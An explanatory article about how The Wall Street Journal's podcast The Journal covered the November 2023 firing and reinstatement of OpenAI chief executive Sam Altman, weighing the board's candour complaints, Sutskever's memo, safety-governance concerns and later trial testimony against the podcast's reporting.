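# The Wall Street Journal podcast The Journal on Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI

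## The podcast, the five days at OpenAI and the episodes that covered them

The Journal is a weekday news podcast that the Wall Street Journal produces with Spotify. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Tuesday evening OpenAI announced that he was coming back.

Two episodes of The Journal from that winter cover these events. "OpenAI's Weekend of Absolute Chaos" (the November episode) came out on 20 November 2023, a day before the announcement of Altman's return, so it covers only the firing and the upheaval that followed. "Artificial: Episode 4, Behind Sam Altman's Firing" (the final episode) came out on 14 January 2024 and covers events from the firing to the return. It is the last of four parts in the series *Artificial: The OpenAI Story*, which appeared in The Journal's feed.

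The Wall Street Journal's podcast *The Journal* began in June 2019. In autumn 2023 its feed listed Kate Linebaugh and Ryan Knutson as hosts, "with Jessica Mendoza". Linebaugh stayed until 2025. Episodes usually last 15 to 25 minutes, and in most of them a host interviews one or more of the newspaper's reporters about a story they have been working on. The reporters who explain Altman's firing on the podcast also covered it for the newspaper, so when an episode and a Wall Street Journal article agree, they are usually based on the same reporting and are not independent evidence.

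### OpenAI's board and the company it controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would serve humanity at large rather than shareholders. In The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* (2024), Linebaugh describes AGI as a system as smart as or smarter than a human. Musk gave $38 million, according to The Journal's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026), a later episode about his lawsuit against the company, but the computing power needed to train AI models costs billions, more than donations could cover. OpenAI therefore created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. Microsoft became the biggest investor, and Vinod Khosla, who put in $50 million, was the first venture investor.

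The charity kept control of the new company. Its board oversaw the for-profit arm and could dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI said the board answered to humanity, not to investors. Shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors and can vote them out, but OpenAI's investors could do neither, however much they had invested. Nobody consulted Microsoft about the firing, and it learned of the decision a couple of minutes before the public did.

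Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the final episode, Linebaugh gives the three-three split but names only Toner among the independent directors. Toner had joined in 2021, after a departing director nominated her for his seat. She tells Linebaugh that much of the board's work dealt with routine matters such as the financial outlook and pay.

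The three independent directors held only half of the board's six seats, so they needed a fourth vote to fire Altman, and Sutskever supplied it. The four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman from the board. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a recap in the Columbia Journalism Review's newsletter, describes Altman's removal as "a surprise coup". It was a surprise, but "coup" is less apt because OpenAI's structure gave these directors the power to choose and dismiss the chief executive.

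### From 17 to 21 November 2023

The final episode supplies most of this chronology.

- Friday 17 November: Altman, in Las Vegas for the Formula One Grand Prix, opens his laptop in his hotel room for a video call. Four directors are on the screen, and Sutskever tells him that he is out. The board then publishes a statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it (the candour complaint) and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quits in solidarity, and three senior researchers follow him.
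- Saturday 18 November: Investors and other allies of Altman in Silicon Valley spend the weekend trying to get him reinstated. The board offers the public no examples to support its statement.
- Sunday 19 November: The board hires an outsider, the former technology executive Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive in Murati's place.
- Monday 20 November: The news breaks that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft. OpenAI staff send the board a letter (the employee letter) threatening to go there too unless the directors resign and Altman returns. About 500 people sign at first. By mid-afternoon the figure is above 95 percent of employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, and Sutskever is one of the signatories. The November episode comes out the same day.
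- Tuesday 21 November: In the evening OpenAI announces that Altman will return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley give up their seats and D'Angelo keeps his. An independent review of the firing is to follow.

The Tuesday announcement came after midnight in New York, so some coverage dates the return to Wednesday, 22 November.

### The November episode

No transcript of the November episode, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI's Weekend of Absolute Chaos*, has surfaced, so this description relies on its show notes. The notes credit one reporter, Deepa Seetharaman, and do not name the host. The episode lasts about 25 minutes. According to the notes, Seetharaman takes listeners through the "twists and turns" since Friday and then explains what might come next for the company.

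The notes also list two of the newspaper's articles as further reading. "Sam Altman Is Out at OpenAI After Board Skirmish" is from the Friday, and "OpenAI Employees Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns" is from the Monday, so the employee letter was already news when the show notes went up. For further listening, the notes link to two older episodes of the podcast, "The Company Behind ChatGPT" and "A Conversation with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Mira Murati". The conversation dates from 20 October 2023, exactly four weeks before the firing. The board first chose Murati to replace Altman, but had replaced her too by Sunday night.

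Other coverage from the same day also shows how unsettled the situation was. In *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, a Fortune newsletter published at 11:33 that morning, Meyer (2023) wrote that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". Within two days both were on their way back to OpenAI. Meyer was less certain about the new leadership, and put "temporarily?" in brackets before mentioning it. Platformer, writing after more than 95 percent of employees had signed the letter, correctly considered further twists almost certain. By Tuesday night, events had overtaken anything Seetharaman said that Monday about OpenAI's future.

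The reasons for the firing were even less clear. The board's only public complaint was that Altman had been less than candid, and it gave no examples. Keach Hagey, another of the newspaper's reporters, says in the final episode that this silence "left a big hole", which outsiders filled with guesses about a personnel matter, a business blunder or a concealed AI breakthrough. The specific complaints that the reporters later pieced together come from the January episode. The November episode is more useful as a record of how the crisis looked while it was happening than as an explanation of the firing.

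### The series *Artificial*

The Wall Street Journal's *Introducing* (2023), a three-minute trailer for the series, came out on 29 November, eight days after Altman's return was announced. Four episodes followed, with a four-week gap between the second and the third. All four came out on Sundays, outside the show's weekday schedule.

| Episode | Released | Length | Host and reporters | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
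| "OpenAI's Weekend of Absolute Chaos" | 20 November 2023 | About 25 minutes | Deepa Seetharaman; host not credited in the notes | The firing and the weekend after it |
| "Introducing – Artificial: The OpenAI Story" | 29 November 2023 | 3 minutes | – | Trailer for the series |
| "Artificial: Episode 1, The Dream" | 3 December 2023 | – | Kate Linebaugh, series host | OpenAI's idealistic beginnings |
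| "Artificial: Episode 2, Selling Out" | 10 December 2023 | – | Kate Linebaugh, series host | The turn towards commercial money |
| "Artificial: Episode 3, ChatGPT" | 7 January 2024 | – | Kate Linebaugh, series host | The chatbot that made the company famous |
| "Artificial: Episode 4, Behind Sam Altman's Firing" | 14 January 2024 | A little over half an hour | Kate Linebaugh, with Deepa Seetharaman, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin | The firing and the return |

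The trailer's description already contains the thesis that OpenAI's leaders "would compromise nearly every one of their founding ideals" and that the company "nearly tore itself apart in the process". Listeners who hear the series in order reach the firing as the climax of a story about a charity drifting into commerce. That may be a sound reading of OpenAI's history, but why four directors voted as they did on 17 November is a separate question. The final episode contains material on both.

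Linebaugh introduces the final episode on air as "the firing and the unfiring of Sam Altman", which differs from its listed title. Most of its new information comes from Seetharaman, Hagey and Jin, who spoke to dozens of people, including current and former OpenAI employees, investors, and Altman's friends and former co-workers. The episode names very few of these people, and the reporters mostly paraphrase them, so listeners have to trust the newspaper's judgement about who was in a position to know.

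Khosla and Toner are the two participants who gave the podcast interviews on the record. Khosla backed Altman from the first hours and calls the directors "a kooky board that was doing kooky things". Toner voted to dismiss him, and she is the only one of the four people who carried out the firing to speak to the podcast about it. She declines to discuss Altman's relationship with the board or whether the directors thought OpenAI was close to AGI. When Linebaugh asks why they fired him, she replies that an internal investigation is under way and that she does not want to interfere with it. OpenAI declined to make Altman available, so his voice comes from an interview he gave to a different podcast. Sutskever did not respond to the reporters, but his lawyer told them that some accounts of his actions were inaccurate. The episode does not specify which accounts.

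### Coverage of the return, and later episodes

The daily show seems not to have devoted an episode to Altman's return at the time. The 21 November episode cannot have covered it, because The Journal comes out by 4 p.m. and the return was announced that evening. The next day's episode, The Journal's *Canned or Homemade?* (2023), is a Thanksgiving piece about the cranberry cooperative Ocean Spray. No episode about the return is known from the rest of the month, but one may exist, because what the feed carried on 24, 28 and 30 November is unconfirmed.

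The newspaper did report the return promptly in audio, on a different podcast. Its news bulletin, WSJ What's News, ran "Sam Altman Is Out at OpenAI" on 17 November and "Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO" on 22 November. Searches for the Wall Street Journal's podcast coverage easily turn up these bulletins instead of The Journal's longer episodes. The Wall Street Journal's *The Inside Story of Sam Altman's Firing–and Rehiring–at OpenAI* (2025), released in April, can cause the same confusion. In it, Hagey revisits the events with the host Victoria Craig, but it also belongs to another of the newspaper's podcasts.

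The Journal has returned to the firing at least twice, on 1 October 2024 and on 15 May 2026. In the 2026 episode, the 23-minute "Musk vs. Altman", Mendoza talks to the reporter Angel Au-Yeung, who had watched the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California. Musk wanted Altman removed as chief executive and about $180 billion transferred to OpenAI's charitable parent, arguing that the company had abandoned the mission he had paid for. The five days of November 2023, by then nicknamed "the blip", came up in court because Musk's lawyers wanted to persuade the jury that Altman was untrustworthy, and the board had publicly accused him of lacking candour. Au-Yeung notes that many of the accusations of lying had little to do with the for-profit conversion at the centre of the case. The episode came out the day after closing arguments, before the jury had begun to deliberate.

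Both of these later episodes disclose that News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has a content licensing partnership with OpenAI, announced on 22 May 2024. Listeners to The Journal's coverage since then may reasonably want to know about this commercial tie, although the May 2026 episode gives plenty of time to the case against Altman. The November episode and all of *Artificial* came out before the announcement, and the last episode of *Artificial* preceded it by about four months.

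## The complaints that led the board to fire Altman

In the final episode of the Wall Street Journal's series, the reporters found no single act behind Altman's dismissal. Seetharaman says the directors had misgivings "on and off for a while" because they felt he did not always tell them the truth. She compares the complaints to paper cuts, none of them fatal but painful when someone has 25. The reporters describe a quarrel over a research paper that Toner co-wrote, a list of incidents that Sutskever took to the independent directors, and another list from a group of senior executives. Linebaugh concludes that all three contributed to the firing.

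Several of the people involved have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Lawyers deposed Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and in May 2026 the jury heard testimony from Sutskever, Altman, Toner, McCauley and Murati. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman and repeatedly to Altman himself.

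Later accounts support the paper-cut explanation. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley told the court that the board had "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by OpenAI's own senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Marantz says in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow looked for a smoking gun but found an accumulation of small episodes. Directors are the best witnesses to their own reasons, so this part of the podcast's account is secure, though it is harder to establish whether the individual complaints were fair.

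### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In the paper, published in October 2023, Toner and her co-authors criticised how OpenAI had released ChatGPT, questioned whether it had acted responsibly, and praised its competitor Anthropic. Altman told Toner that a board member should not criticise the company in this way. She later told the board that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased things better.

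Altman then spoke to the other directors one by one and tried to get Toner removed. According to Seetharaman, he misrepresented what one independent director had told him, making it seem that this director was on his side. The directors found out when they compared notes. The misrepresentation probably did more damage than the argument about the paper. Most of the other complaints reached the directors from inside the company, but they could check this one among themselves.

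Sutskever said in his deposition that he too thought the paper was a strange thing for a director to publish, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it, so Altman had an ally on the board when he tried to remove her. Soon afterwards, Sutskever cast the fourth vote to fire Altman. On the podcast, Linebaugh describes Altman as going "behind Helen's back" but does not mention Sutskever's support.

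Sutskever's support does not clear Altman of misquoting a colleague, since a director could want Toner gone and still object to being misled about who else agreed. The podcast never identifies the misquoted director or gives the words in question, and the story can only have started with the directors who compared notes. Toner refused to discuss the paper with Linebaugh, but in May 2024 she gave an interview accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, described it as her first extensive remarks on the subject. Sutskever has confirmed the quarrel over the paper and the effort to remove her, but the alleged misquotation is still the directors' word against Altman's general denial that he deceived them.

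### Sutskever's list

According to Seetharaman, Sutskever's own grievance was that Altman had told him he would set the company's research direction, then promoted another researcher to a role that implied the same thing. Sutskever saw this as an example of Altman pitting people against each other. In autumn 2023 he brought the independent directors a list of roughly 20 incidents in which, he said, Altman had misled executives. The reporters did not know exactly what was on the list.

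In the deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. One section dealt with Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which sounds like the dispute Seetharaman describes.

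The podcast gets the order of events wrong by having Sutskever arrive with a list before the discussions begin. Sutskever testified that he talked to the independent directors first, and that they then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Toner's testimony fits this order, since she said that a starting point was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns.

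Sutskever's doubts also went back further than the episode suggests. Seetharaman says that after the senior executives complained, Sutskever concluded that Altman should go. At the trial, according to a report carried by 97.9 WEVE, he confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He had said in his deposition that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this came about because several directors left. So he was considering Altman's removal before 2023, when the podcast places the disagreement over research. The disagreement may have strengthened his view, but it probably did not create it. Republic World reported that he spent the year gathering evidence. That goes further than his deposition, in which he said that he had considered removal for a year and had collected the screenshots because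 the directors asked for them.

The weakest part of the memo was its evidence. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned. One of those claims involved a safety review. According to Futurism, Murati has testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. The memo described an episode of this kind involving GPT-4 Turbo, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

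The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had talked to them, and he did not remember discussing it with other directors. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he denied that any new facts had changed his view. Murati's testimony now provides a firsthand account of some of what he wrote. In November 2023, however, the memo gave the directors her claims secondhand, and there is little sign that anyone had checked them.

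### The senior executives

The last group of complaints on the podcast came from senior executives, who went to the board "separately" from Sutskever. They told the directors that Altman was setting people against each other and that it was becoming hard to work there. The episode does not name the executives.

McCauley confirmed in her testimony that senior leaders' concerns were among the board's reasons. She also said the directors were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Murati is the best-documented critic. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that the board seized partly on her criticism. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) describes her recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her and with others.

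"Separately" is misleading, or at least incomplete, because Murati supplied most of the screenshots for the memo, and Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Seetharaman presents Sutskever's list and the executives' list as distinct, so a listener would naturally take the second as corroborating the first. If Murati was also among the executives who approached the board, however, the directors heard some of the same complaints twice. Other executives may well have had their own grievances, but it is still unclear how many did and what they told the directors.

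Murati's position is also disputed. She testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing because she feared the company would collapse. This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's account of long conversations about removing Altman. She may have changed her mind, or she may have wanted Altman to behave differently but keep his job. OpenAI told the podcast that its senior leadership team unanimously asked for him back, so that team presumably included some of the executives who had complained.

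The phrase "pitting people against each other" also covered different kinds of conduct. Farrow describes a meeting at which Altman accused Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI, and Amodei's sister Daniela of working against him. Altman said he had heard this from another executive. When that executive came into the room and denied it, Altman reportedly denied having said so. If the account is accurate, he contradicted himself in front of witnesses. But Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in how people see his rival.

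Sutskever's memo contained a milder example that also involved Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, though he thought the conditions were unfair. This complaint was about indecision, a management failing, and does little to support a charge of lying.

### From the closed discussions to the video call

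According to the podcast, Sutskever's list set off weeks of private discussion between him and the three independent directors. He has since said that he sent the memo only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He left Altman out because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman, which the episode does not mention.

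On the call of 17 November, the directors gave Altman almost no explanation, and a few minutes later he was locked out of his laptop. When employees asked at a staff meeting whether they would ever learn what Altman had done, Sutskever said no, according to Hagey.

If the directors believed that Altman would talk his way out of trouble, they had some reason to act without warning him. But this also meant that Altman had no chance to answer the memo, and that the directors entered a public fight relying on many claims that the memo's author had not verified. Sutskever now says the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

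### Toner's interview and Altman's earlier jobs

Toner says little about the decision itself in her interview with Linebaugh. She says the directors knew the weekend "would not be a joyride", but she will not add to what the press has reported about their reasons because of the internal investigation.

Toner also notes that several outlets have reported "patterns of manipulative and power hungry behavior" by Altman, in earlier jobs and within OpenAI's management team. The charge is serious, and it matters that a director who voted to fire him chose to repeat it. But she attributes it to press reports, not to anything she saw herself, so it adds no new evidence. She had been plainer with the same newspaper a month earlier, when *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* (Bobrowsky, 2023) reported her view that the reason was a lack of trust, not safety.

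Linebaugh uses Toner's remark to introduce the newspaper's reporting on Altman's past. Jin says many partners at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman led before OpenAI, thought he was an absent leader who promoted his own brand ahead of the organisation. Some decided he needed to go, and he resigned. At Loopt, his first start-up, employees twice urged the board to fire him, calling his conduct "deceptive and chaotic", but the board kept him on both times. Altman says he does not recall complaints at Loopt beyond an annual review of the chief executive, and that he considers himself a better leader than manager.

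Accusations from three workplaces are harder to dismiss as a clash with one colleague, but they do not prove that Altman misled OpenAI's board. Jin describes the complaint from Y Combinator as mostly about absence and self-promotion. She does not quite say that the incubator fired Altman, a claim its co-founder Paul Graham has publicly disputed.

The directors had heard the Y Combinator story before the firing. Sutskever wrote in his memo that the incubator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was repeating what Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had told her, and he never checked it with Lightcap. Jin does not claim that the directors knew about Loopt, so that episode is better treated as background on Altman than as a cause of his dismissal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also used older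 criticism from Altman's career to attack his credibility at the trial.

### How the podcast's sourcing held up

Nearly all the sources were anonymous, so listeners in January 2024 could not check most of these claims or tell whether the person who described Sutskever's list had read it or only heard about it.

The reporting has held up well on the main points. The list was real, senior executives had complained, and the directors who have testified describe their reasons in much the same terms as Seetharaman does. The reporters mainly missed how the complaints fitted together, especially Murati's role in supplying the evidence. They also left out a grievance about the launch of ChatGPT. Toner said in her May 2024 interview that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, and Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication.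 Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral, but her account agrees with Toner's.

Readers have good reason to be careful with anonymous criticism of Altman. Farrow says that rivals, including intermediaries for Musk, circulated lurid allegations about Altman's private life, and that he and Marantz looked for months and found no evidence for them. Sutskever is a better witness than an unnamed source, and he has had interests both for and against OpenAI. He now runs a competing AI company, but when he was deposed he still held a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

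### Altman's answer in court

Altman responded in court on 12 May 2026. In The Journal's episode on the trial, Au-Yeung recounts that Altman told the jury there had clearly been "a misunderstanding" and "a breach of trust", and apologised. This was a limited concession, because a misunderstanding can happen without anyone lying. Under cross-examination, he would not accept that the board had fired him for dishonesty, according to a second report in The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

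He had been somewhat more forthcoming with the New Yorker. Farrow says Altman spoke of having had some problems of this kind, of changing over time, and of being a people pleaser. Farrow doubts that Altman is especially Machiavellian and thinks he tends to tell people what they want to hear. That would explain many of the complaints, including Murati's about contradictory messages, without any plan to deceive. It would be less of an excuse for inventing a director's support for removing Toner, if Altman did that. The trial could not settle whether the board had judged Altman correctly, because the jury's verdict concerned Musk's claims against OpenAI.

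## What part safety and governance concerns played

People have explained the board's decision in three ways. The first is that the directors fired Altman because something OpenAI had built frightened them. The second is that they fired him for a lack of candour that any company's board might punish, and that safety had nothing to do with it. The third is that his lack of candour mattered for safety, because the directors had to keep OpenAI's technology safe and could not do so if they could not believe what the chief executive told them. Later evidence fits the third explanation best. The final episode includes parts of this explanation, but Linebaugh and the reporters never quite connect them.

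### The theory of a dangerous discovery

Elon Musk gave the best-known version of the first account. In a clip that Linebaugh plays in the final episode, Musk tells a conference he is "quite concerned" that OpenAI has discovered some dangerous element of AI, then calls this his guess. He had left OpenAI in 2018 and cites no source in the clip. Linebaugh presents his idea as one of several theories that spread while the board kept quiet, and none of the reporters endorses it.

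In The Wall Street Journal's recording, Toner says only "Pass" when Linebaugh asks whether there was concern that OpenAI was on the verge of AGI. She refused nearly every question, including those about her paper and about Altman's relationship with the board, so this refusal reveals little. According to Hetzner, in May 2024, after the investigation had closed, she disputed the speculation that a technological advance had frightened the directors.

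The investor Vinod Khosla instead blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about advanced AI. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, calls Khosla's version a false story that Altman's allies spread. Zvi is not neutral. He concluded early on that Altman deserved to be fired, and he shares the worries about AI that Khosla was mocking. But the law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the firing, which had no such sympathies, reached the same conclusion on this point. No director has said that a particular model or discovery prompted the vote.

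### Mission and money in *Artificial*

The podcast series discusses safety at length, mostly as part of OpenAI's history. In "Selling Out", the second episode, Linebaugh lists three commitments from OpenAI's founding: to share its research, to build AGI safely, and to work for the good of the world instead of for shareholders. These became harder to keep once the researchers found that larger language models worked better, because larger models cost far more to train. After Musk left, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman offered about $50 million, a small fraction of what OpenAI said it needed.

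Hoffman also joined the board. He tells Linebaugh about a staff meeting at which Altman asked what he would do if Altman was not handling AI "responsibly enough". Hoffman first said he would help him. When Altman pressed him, Hoffman said he would fire him, which was the answer Altman wanted the staff to hear. Altman had therefore presented his own dismissal as a safeguard years before the board fired him.

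In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and received the sole right to license OpenAI's technology for future products. Seetharaman says some executives, engineers and researchers feared Microsoft would sell products based on the technology before OpenAI had tested it enough. Ben Mann, who worked on the language model GPT-3 and helped prepare the demonstrations that won Microsoft over, says the deal "felt kind of scary". Around the end of 2020 he and ten colleagues left, and some of them founded Anthropic. OpenAI told the podcast that its mission and principles had not changed.

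Linebaugh returns to this history in the closing minutes of the final episode. She says OpenAI's founders dreamed of better medicine, education and lives, but also feared the destruction AI could cause. One of the reporters says this "paranoia" is "baked into the weird way the board was composed". Hagey adds that once enormous sums are involved, no governance structure will stop people with money from getting what they want.

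The passage explains why a charity's directors had the power to fire the head of a company that a share sale was about to value at almost $90 billion. In explaining why they used that power, the reporters describe all three sets of complaints in terms of trust and management. Even in the quarrel over Toner's paper, the directors objected to how Altman behaved towards them afterwards. The reporting in the rest of the episode does not support the idea that the fear caused the firing, though a listener who remembers mainly the ending could think so.

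### Why the directors needed to trust Altman

Toner had tied trust to the board's duties a month before the final episode came out. In a Wall Street Journal interview on 7 December 2023, she gave trust, not safety, as the reason for the firing. She also said that the directors wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", and that this mission came first, as Fortune reported that day. After stepping down, she wrote on X that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

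These statements are compatible if "safety" covers more than a specific hazard. Toner denies that a hazard prompted the vote, but her remarks about supervision suggest that the directors doubted they would find out about one.

Toner also told the newspaper that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign at once. She called this an intimidation tactic. She replied that even the company's destruction could "align with the mission". Her reply follows from the structure OpenAI had chosen, in which the directors were responsible for a charitable purpose and the company was a means to it. Her critics could still reasonably find it alarming, especially if they worked there.

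McCauley has since made the same connection under oath, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which OpenAI won on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she also testified that she was concerned Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to function.

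Sutskever went further than either of them. On WNYC Studios' programme, Marantz quotes him as saying he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". According to passages from the New Yorker investigation reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Sutskever concluded that Altman's conduct did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". His concern about AI was who would be in charge when it became powerful. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors similarly read the internal memos as proof that Altman, whose job entrusted him with humanity's future, could not be trusted.

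One board member used less grand terms, telling the New Yorker that the problem was more "a practical inability to govern the company". The directors who voted together may have given safety different weight, and one who cared only about competent management could have reached the same decision as Sutskever.

### The GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

Directors who have lost a public fight have an obvious reason to say they acted out of concern for humanity's future. Specific incidents are better evidence than their own accounts, and several have become public since the podcast series ended.

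In May 2024, Toner said on another podcast, The TED AI Show, that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said the directors could therefore hardly tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She gave no details, but Hagey's later book on OpenAI describes an incident that fits her account. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the language model GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

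Here the complaint about candour is also the complaint about safety. The directors could object without believing that the other two enhancements were dangerous, because they depended on Altman's reports to know whether the committee was doing its job, and this report was wrong. It is unclear from the summary whether he lied or was careless, but either would have been a problem for a board trying to supervise him.

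Hagey also found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman failed to tell the board. According to the New Yorker passages in Zvi's post, McCauley heard about it when an employee took her aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored". The worried employees in "Selling Out" had feared that Microsoft would skip this kind of check, but the complaint against Altman is that he didn't disclose it.

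The item in Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review raises the same question. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when lawyers asked whether she believed what Altman had told her about the legal team's clearance. Zvi, drawing on Hagey's reporting, thinks that skipping the review was defensible but misreporting the lawyers' opinion was not. According to The Mendocino Voice, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling people it needed none. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer and asked him to assume those facts, so his testimony helps explain why a board would care but is not evidence of whether it happened.

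Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo item in a memo he wrote before the firing, so the independent directors had at least one complaint about a safety review that autumn. They did not add the subject afterwards to make their decision look better. The podcast's reporters had not learned which complaints he had listed, which probably explains why the final episode's account of the firing doesn't mention safety reviews.

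### The ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund

Toner's most quoted example from May 2024, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, is weaker, though ChatGPT's later success makes it sound extraordinary. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. Few people inside the company expected much of it. One employee said that staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

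Altman may therefore have honestly thought the launch too minor to mention. Toner's story is better evidence that the directors heard little about OpenAI's products than that Altman deceived them about safety.

Toner had a stronger governance complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund that Altman legally owned. She said he had not told the board about his ownership, even though he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund, and that it was put in his name temporarily because this was the quickest way to start. He no longer owned it by April 2024. Even if Altman gained nothing from the arrangement, the directors had reason to want to know about it, because the nonprofit's control was supposed to rest with people who did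 not stand to profit from the business.

### What WilmerHale found

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that kept Toner from answering Linebaugh's questions. A special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the firm on 8 December 2023. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, about two months after the final episode.

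WilmerHale traced the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that worries about unsafe or insecure products had not driven the decision, and neither had the speed of OpenAI's work, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and other outsiders. The firm also concluded that the board's public announcement, including its complaint about Altman's candour, had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

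These findings are strong evidence against the theory of a dangerous discovery, but they don't show that safety played no part. The summary rules out OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners as a cause. It does not rule out Altman's statements to the board, which are the subject of Toner's complaint. A director who stopped trusting Altman because of a false report about a safety committee could agree with the whole summary.

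WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning that the directors were free to dismiss or keep him. Fortune (2024) overstated this as a finding that the board should not have fired him, but correctly noted that the summary did not explain why the board had lost trust in him. OpenAI's new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

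Toner and McCauley were not persuaded. In a May 2024 essay for the Economist, they argued that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Hagey makes a similar remark at the end of the podcast series. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that both women had given the review ample input, and that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. They added that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact.

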